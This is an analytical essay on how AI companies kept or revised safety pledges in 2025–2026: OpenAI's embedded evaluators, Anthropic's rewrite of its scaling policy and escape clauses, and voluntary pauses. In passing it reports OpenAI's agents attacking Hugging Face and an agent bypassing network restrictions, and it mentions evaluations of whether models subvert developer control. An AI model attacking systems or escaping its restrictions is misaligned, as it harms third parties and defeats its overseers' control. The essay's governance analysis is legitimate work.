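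Several of the ten, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the week or so before the summit, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. xAI had only a draft by then, covering models it had not yet begun to develop, so whether it met the Seoul deadline depends on whether a draft counts. It promised a revised version within three months, but missed that date and published one in August. None of the six companies that had not published publicly announced that they were leaving, and they kept whatever credit they had gained by signing.

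A published framework is also weak evidence of how safe a company is. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Mistral, which had missed the deadline, came last, but xAI also failed, although it had at least published something. DeepSeek had not signed at Seoul, yet its grade was no worse than those of xAI and Mistral, which had.

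### Google drops its pledge on weapons

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published AI principles. They included a list of applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without that list. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which could allow military work that the old list ruled out.

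In an accompanying post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The post was mainly a progress report on responsible AI and did not draw attention to the missing list. Reporters found the change by comparing the versions.

Google dropped its promise quietly, but it was hardly defecting from a restraint its rivals shared. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier, Meta had opened its models to American national-security agencies in November 2024, and Microsoft and Amazon had long sold technology to the armed forces. Google was catching up with its rivals rather than exploiting them. The people with most reason to feel let down were the employees who had won the promise and anyone who had joined the company because of it.

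Some of those employees thought Google had already been breaking its principles by selling cloud computing to the Israeli government under a 2021 contract. Google denied that the contract was for weapons or intelligence work. If the employees were right, the new text described Google's conduct more accurately than the old one, and outsiders could at least stop relying on a limit that no longer held. By 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were treating the industry's turn to military uses as an emerging risk.

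### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

OpenAI's case is harder because it has not withdrawn its promise. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. NPR quotes him as calling this "employee level" access in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

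| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
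| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors will see much that outsiders normally do not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement that they receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months.

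But an employee can usually talk to colleagues without asking permission, whereas Apollo's terms require the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone outside the approved group who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages either. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because it is unfavourable.

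Transluce, one of the assessors, describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks, beginning in early December, with a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report.

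The critics' main worry is that OpenAI can steer the assessors away from whatever it wants to hide. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired all saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that auditors were haggling with the company over small improvements in access during his last week there. He recalled asking colleagues why, since Altman had already promised access publicly. The newsletter also pointed out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor whose scope covers one training run probably won't notice a skipped test, though an employee might by chance.

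Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI, but the assessors themselves published most of the terms it criticises.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. It also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, whose terms include an outside assessor but not employee-level access. The four agreements could therefore satisfy the Accord but fall short of the September pledge.

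The first phase improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it queried the model from outside through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers got a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. Apollo now has four months, and it may say publicly how redactions affect its conclusions.

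A company can reasonably start small when outsiders are about to see its most sensitive work, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken its pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will also publish which of its requests for access OpenAI granted and which it refused. If the second assessment has much the same limits as the first, and OpenAI has neither revised the pledge nor acknowledged that the assessments fall short of it, that silence will be hard to distinguish from non-compliance.

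Whether Anthropic has kept its own pledge is harder to establish. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as updated on 23 July 2026, describes its practice seven weeks before the pledge. METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States had tested its models, and outside evaluations ran through an API. Embedding evaluators is supposed to improve on that kind of access, so this testing can't count as fulfilling the pledge. Anthropic deserves credit for proposing the idea, but outsiders need the same evidence from it as from OpenAI, starting with who the evaluators are, which employees they can speak to freely, and what they may publish without the company's consent.

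## AI companies' pause commitments and their revision in 2026

Under a pause commitment, a company promises to stop training or releasing models when the required safeguards are not in place. Keeping that promise can mean losing its place in the market, a larger sacrifice than the secrecy it gives up by admitting evaluators. Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in September 2023 and withdrew most of it in February 2026.

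### How Anthropic's promise worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft for models that could, for example, help people with modest training make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, as it recalled when it announced the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

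The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for tests whenever a model's effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Because a model might cross a threshold between tests, Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If a half-trained model came within that margin of the biological weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic would need to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready before the model crossed the threshold, or pause. Version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, still allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough below the threshold or had the required safeguards.

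Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it did not follow every detail of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late in the first year, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy. The promise came closest to mattering in May 2025, when the company could no longer make a good case that its new model, Claude Opus 4, posed little risk of helping novices make weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and released the model. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect a risk that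 comes from large numbers of users. The argument may be right, but the timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard so that it could meet it.

### Escape clauses

METR helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and saw that cautious companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested a clause letting a company continue in that case, but only if the company said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first clause covered little more than a global emergency. Williams and Freund note that the second version, from October 2024, broadened it to cover any rival that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their own clauses in 2025.

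| Clause | When the company may relax its safeguards | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Rivals' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and lobbying and other remedies have failed | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it is using the clause and that its scaling is unsafe |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
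| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the danger and stay more protective than the rival |

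In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk. The framework had no separate clause about rivals, but the threshold still depended on them, because Meta's model would no longer meet it once a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe.

Some of these clauses are easier to use than others. METR's would be embarrassing to use, since few chief executives want to tell regulators that their own product is unsafe. DeepMind's had no comparable deterrent. OpenAI's had the most conditions, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

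### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised whenever the required safeguards were not ready, subject to the escape clause | Promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
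| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| Models able to replace a junior researcher | Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public accounts of risk | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
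| Future safeguards | Largely undefined standards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals that are not binding |

Anthropic also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the channel for anonymous complaints, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The actual terms are more complicated and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near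 that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Its separate promise to match a competitor's better safeguards at a similar cost does not require a delay.

These two promises don't cover the situation that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one competitor has excellent safeguards while the other has hardly any. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. The promise that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead also ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has one. If its lead is three months, a pause might last about that long.

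Anthropic can still go ahead when it thinks the industry's models pose a high risk, if it argues that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. This resembles METR's escape clause, except that Anthropic would be following its normal procedure instead of making an exception to it.

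According to Williams and Freund, the underlying change is in where Anthropic starts. It used to begin with demanding safeguards and could relax them if other companies did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if other companies do, or if it is clearly ahead.

### Later revisions and a threshold reached

Anthropic issued four more versions by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, which is an intention rather than a commitment. Later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The July version requires Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular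 clearance.

The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI itself, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. For example, if AI tools kept progress constant when it would otherwise have fallen to half its usual pace, they would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is reasonable, but both changes made the threshold harder to reach as Anthropic was getting closer to it.

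Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

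Under the old policy, a similar finding would probably have led to demands for safeguards against theft by states, or for a pause. The new policy instead requires Anthropic to pursue its Roadmap goals and publish its risk assessment. Anthropic was also considering a further revision to keep humans in control of frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

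### Karnofsky's reasons and the replies

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On the day of the change he published a long defence of it, speaking for himself rather than the company.

He began with the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. If staff had concluded that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop work for years, so they were under enormous pressure to find that it did not. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. The November declaration is some evidence for his view, because Anthropic announced that it had reached a threshold before any one model clearly had. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company selling shares can also be sued for hiding an important risk from investors, which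 would be another reason to make the announcement.

The pressure could equally be a reason to let someone else measure the model's abilities. The newsletter thezvi relays the view of a commenter called aysja that a company has failed to govern itself if it can't trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause. An outside body could have decided whether a model had crossed the threshold while Anthropic kept the promise. Karnofsky considered outside review valuable but experimental, and had trouble finding reviewers who were both expert and free of ties to the company.

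His second reason was that some of the safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect models from state-backed thieves by then without pausing or doing something close to it. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called the highest level of security "currently not possible". But a pause commitment is meant for cases where the safeguards are not ready. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's second post on the rewrite, pointed out that Anthropic describes its industry recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, which implies that doing less is not enough.

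Karnofsky replied that a safeguard nobody can build does not motivate anyone. ASL-3 had worked because it was difficult but achievable, and it had pushed many departments to cooperate on blocking dangerous requests. For ASL-4, staff could choose only between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small security improvements that fell well short of the goal. This is a good argument for adding nearer goals, but it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic had to give up the distant ones. Karnofsky thought having two plans would confuse staff about which to follow.

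### When risk is neither low nor high

The third reason is that evidence about risk can be inconclusive. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after supporting an extensive laboratory trial, it still could not show that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky expected the higher thresholds to bring the same uncertainty. He thought that if Anthropic stopped work because of evidence that convinced nobody else, it would look deluded and have less influence the next time it raised an alarm.

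The old policy handled this uncertainty by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so doubt favoured caution. Karnofsky's difficulty was persuading other people, and a pause might have helped with that too. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic used it to call the risk unacceptable and then justify a release anyway.

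Karnofsky answered that a company near the front is more convincing when it proposes that everyone slow down. Anthropic was near the front when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the heads of rival companies endorsed the idea within hours. That fits Karnofsky's argument, but OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which had given everyone more reason to listen.

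### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Karnofsky also denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma. He said, without naming them, that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning.

That alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone welcomes the others' restraint. But a prisoner's dilemma also requires that these companies prefer universal restraint to none. Suppose one of the six firms in the earlier example cares less about accidents and values each firm's restraint at 0.3 instead of 1. If all six held back, it would gain 1.8 from their combined restraint but lose 2.5 by holding back itself, leaving it 0.7 worse off than if nobody held back. The others therefore could not keep it in a pact by threatening to abandon their own restraint.

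If Karnofsky was right about even one strong competitor, a pause by Anthropic could not have drawn the whole industry into a pact. But the other companies might still have been in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and could have gained from an agreement that left out the indifferent company, provided that company wasn't too dangerous by itself. The endorsements of September 2026 suggest that several leaders prefer shared restraint, although endorsing it is easy. Zuckerberg's rejection of industry-wide coordination suggests that not all of them do. Karnofsky allowed that the situation could change, and he did not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk models if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

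The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon draws a different conclusion from the same competition. He argues that Anthropic should lobby governments and work with competitors to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. If one company cannot safely stop alone, it has reason to seek a collective stop, though that doesn't oblige it to stop first.

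### Why Anthropic did not use its escape clause

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until a threshold forced it to choose, and then used the clause. Karnofsky thought this would teach other developers that they could drop such promises, without public alarm, as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. He thought a revision made in advance and on principle set a better example.

Williams and Freund compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which is the option they prefer. They reacted badly to the rewrite at first, but came to view it more favourably because of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They still think the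 rewrite makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. They also wanted more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's safety goals, and a stronger push for regulation, which Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 partly provides.

Their preference for honesty assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word, and Karnofsky says much the same about every leading developer. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing this in advance but maintained that it had broken important promises people had relied on, making it harder to trust the company and for developers and governments to coordinate.

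An engineer might have turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to stop if its models became too dangerous. When the policy changed, she could not get back the years she had worked there. Anthropic benefited from such choices, as the recruits described in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) show. Outsiders may also have relied on the promise, for instance by defending Anthropic in public or pressing less hard for laws.

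Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and that the escape clause was public. However, Karnofsky conceded that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A company that knows others are relying on a stronger promise than it has made can correct them with little effort, and should do so before they act on it.

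### The Pentagon dispute

On the day version 3.0 appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities. The company denied any connection between the new version and Hegseth's demand, though the timing could easily have led a reader to conclude that it had weakened its safety policy under government pressure.

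The denial is plausible for two reasons. Karnofsky says he began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. Anthropic also refused to give up the limits Hegseth had objected to, and lost its government business as a result. Those limits were not part of the scaling policy, so revising the policy would not have met the Pentagon's demand. The dispute could still have affected when the revision was published or how willing the company was to take on another burdensome commitment, and outsiders have no good way to check either.

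### Did other companies follow?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four companies had weakened their pause commitments, as Williams and Freund had feared. The institute collects company documents and other evidence for its safety index, and a panel of outside experts uses this evidence to grade each company. Comparing documents can show that a company weakened a promise, but not why.

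The order of events makes it hard to attribute all of these changes to version 3.0. Google DeepMind had made its protections depend on other developers' conduct a year earlier, and OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier. Both changes came after Anthropic's broader escape clause of October 2024, so if either company copied Anthropic, it may have copied that clause. Alternatively, all three companies may have responded to the same conditions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Better evidence of imitation would be a company that changed its policy after February 2026 and either adopted Anthropic's wording or cited its decision.

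Anthropic's rewrite was an exit, but its timing weakens the case that it was also a defection, because Anthropic's main competitors had already made their comparable promises conditional and none was pausing in reliance on Anthropic's. Employees and members of the public had the strongest complaint.

### Pauses without a promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in 2026, although no binding promise required it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After an agent bypassed network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models involving tools. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several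 weeks.

Those pauses came after something had gone wrong or come to light. Anthropic described its next pause, in November, as a precaution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident prompted the decision to delay its next model's main training until January. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait several times as long.

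Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, though it had continued to update existing lines in the preceding months. Amodei called the delays costly. He still describes stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

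These episodes show that a company can pause without having promised to. They provide less evidence about whether a promise is useless, because each pause was partial and the company chose when it would end. The old commitment was supposed to hold when the safeguards might take years and the company would rather continue, and nothing in 2026 tested it under those conditions.

### Applying the signs to version 3.0

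The timing of the rewrite is mixed evidence on whether Anthropic was escaping its own rules. No model had yet forced it to pause, and the rewrite had been in preparation for a year, so a sudden escape is unlikely. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, while admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out, and Version 3.0 removed that threshold. Crossing it would have required a written argument about risk rather than an automatic pause. Anthropic had already published a similar report on the model, so removing the threshold spared it little immediate work.

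Anthropic's new policy took effect the day it was announced, so the public had no advance notice. But because the existing safeguards stayed in place, acting without notice gave Anthropic no immediate head start.

Outsiders can check some of its reasons. Anyone can read RAND's judgement on security, and other scientists can examine the laboratory trial. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside the company and his claim about competitors he would not name are harder to verify.

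The conditions for restoring the pause are specific, which supports the view that Anthropic wanted reform. They are also hard to meet, because one careless competitor can block them and Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough. Other developers could test its sincerity by publishing solid safety arguments and asking it to match them.

The replacement requires more disclosure but weakens the one rule that could have stopped a product. Both a company abandoning its commitments and one that sincerely believed the rule was harmful would want this change. Anthropic's openness about what it removed counts in its favour, since a company hoping nobody would notice would hardly have published its reasons.

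The November delay is the best evidence of a real sacrifice, though not proof, because a company that abandoned its commitment would have done so to gain time at the front of the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways that are not obvious.

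Anthropic's conduct since February has mostly matched its new policy. It published another Risk Report in August and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), completed a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early, though it had chosen that goal because it thought it could reach it. The company faces a harder test in January 2027. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by the 15th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That month it must also decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training its next model, and it has said it will wait longer if they are not.
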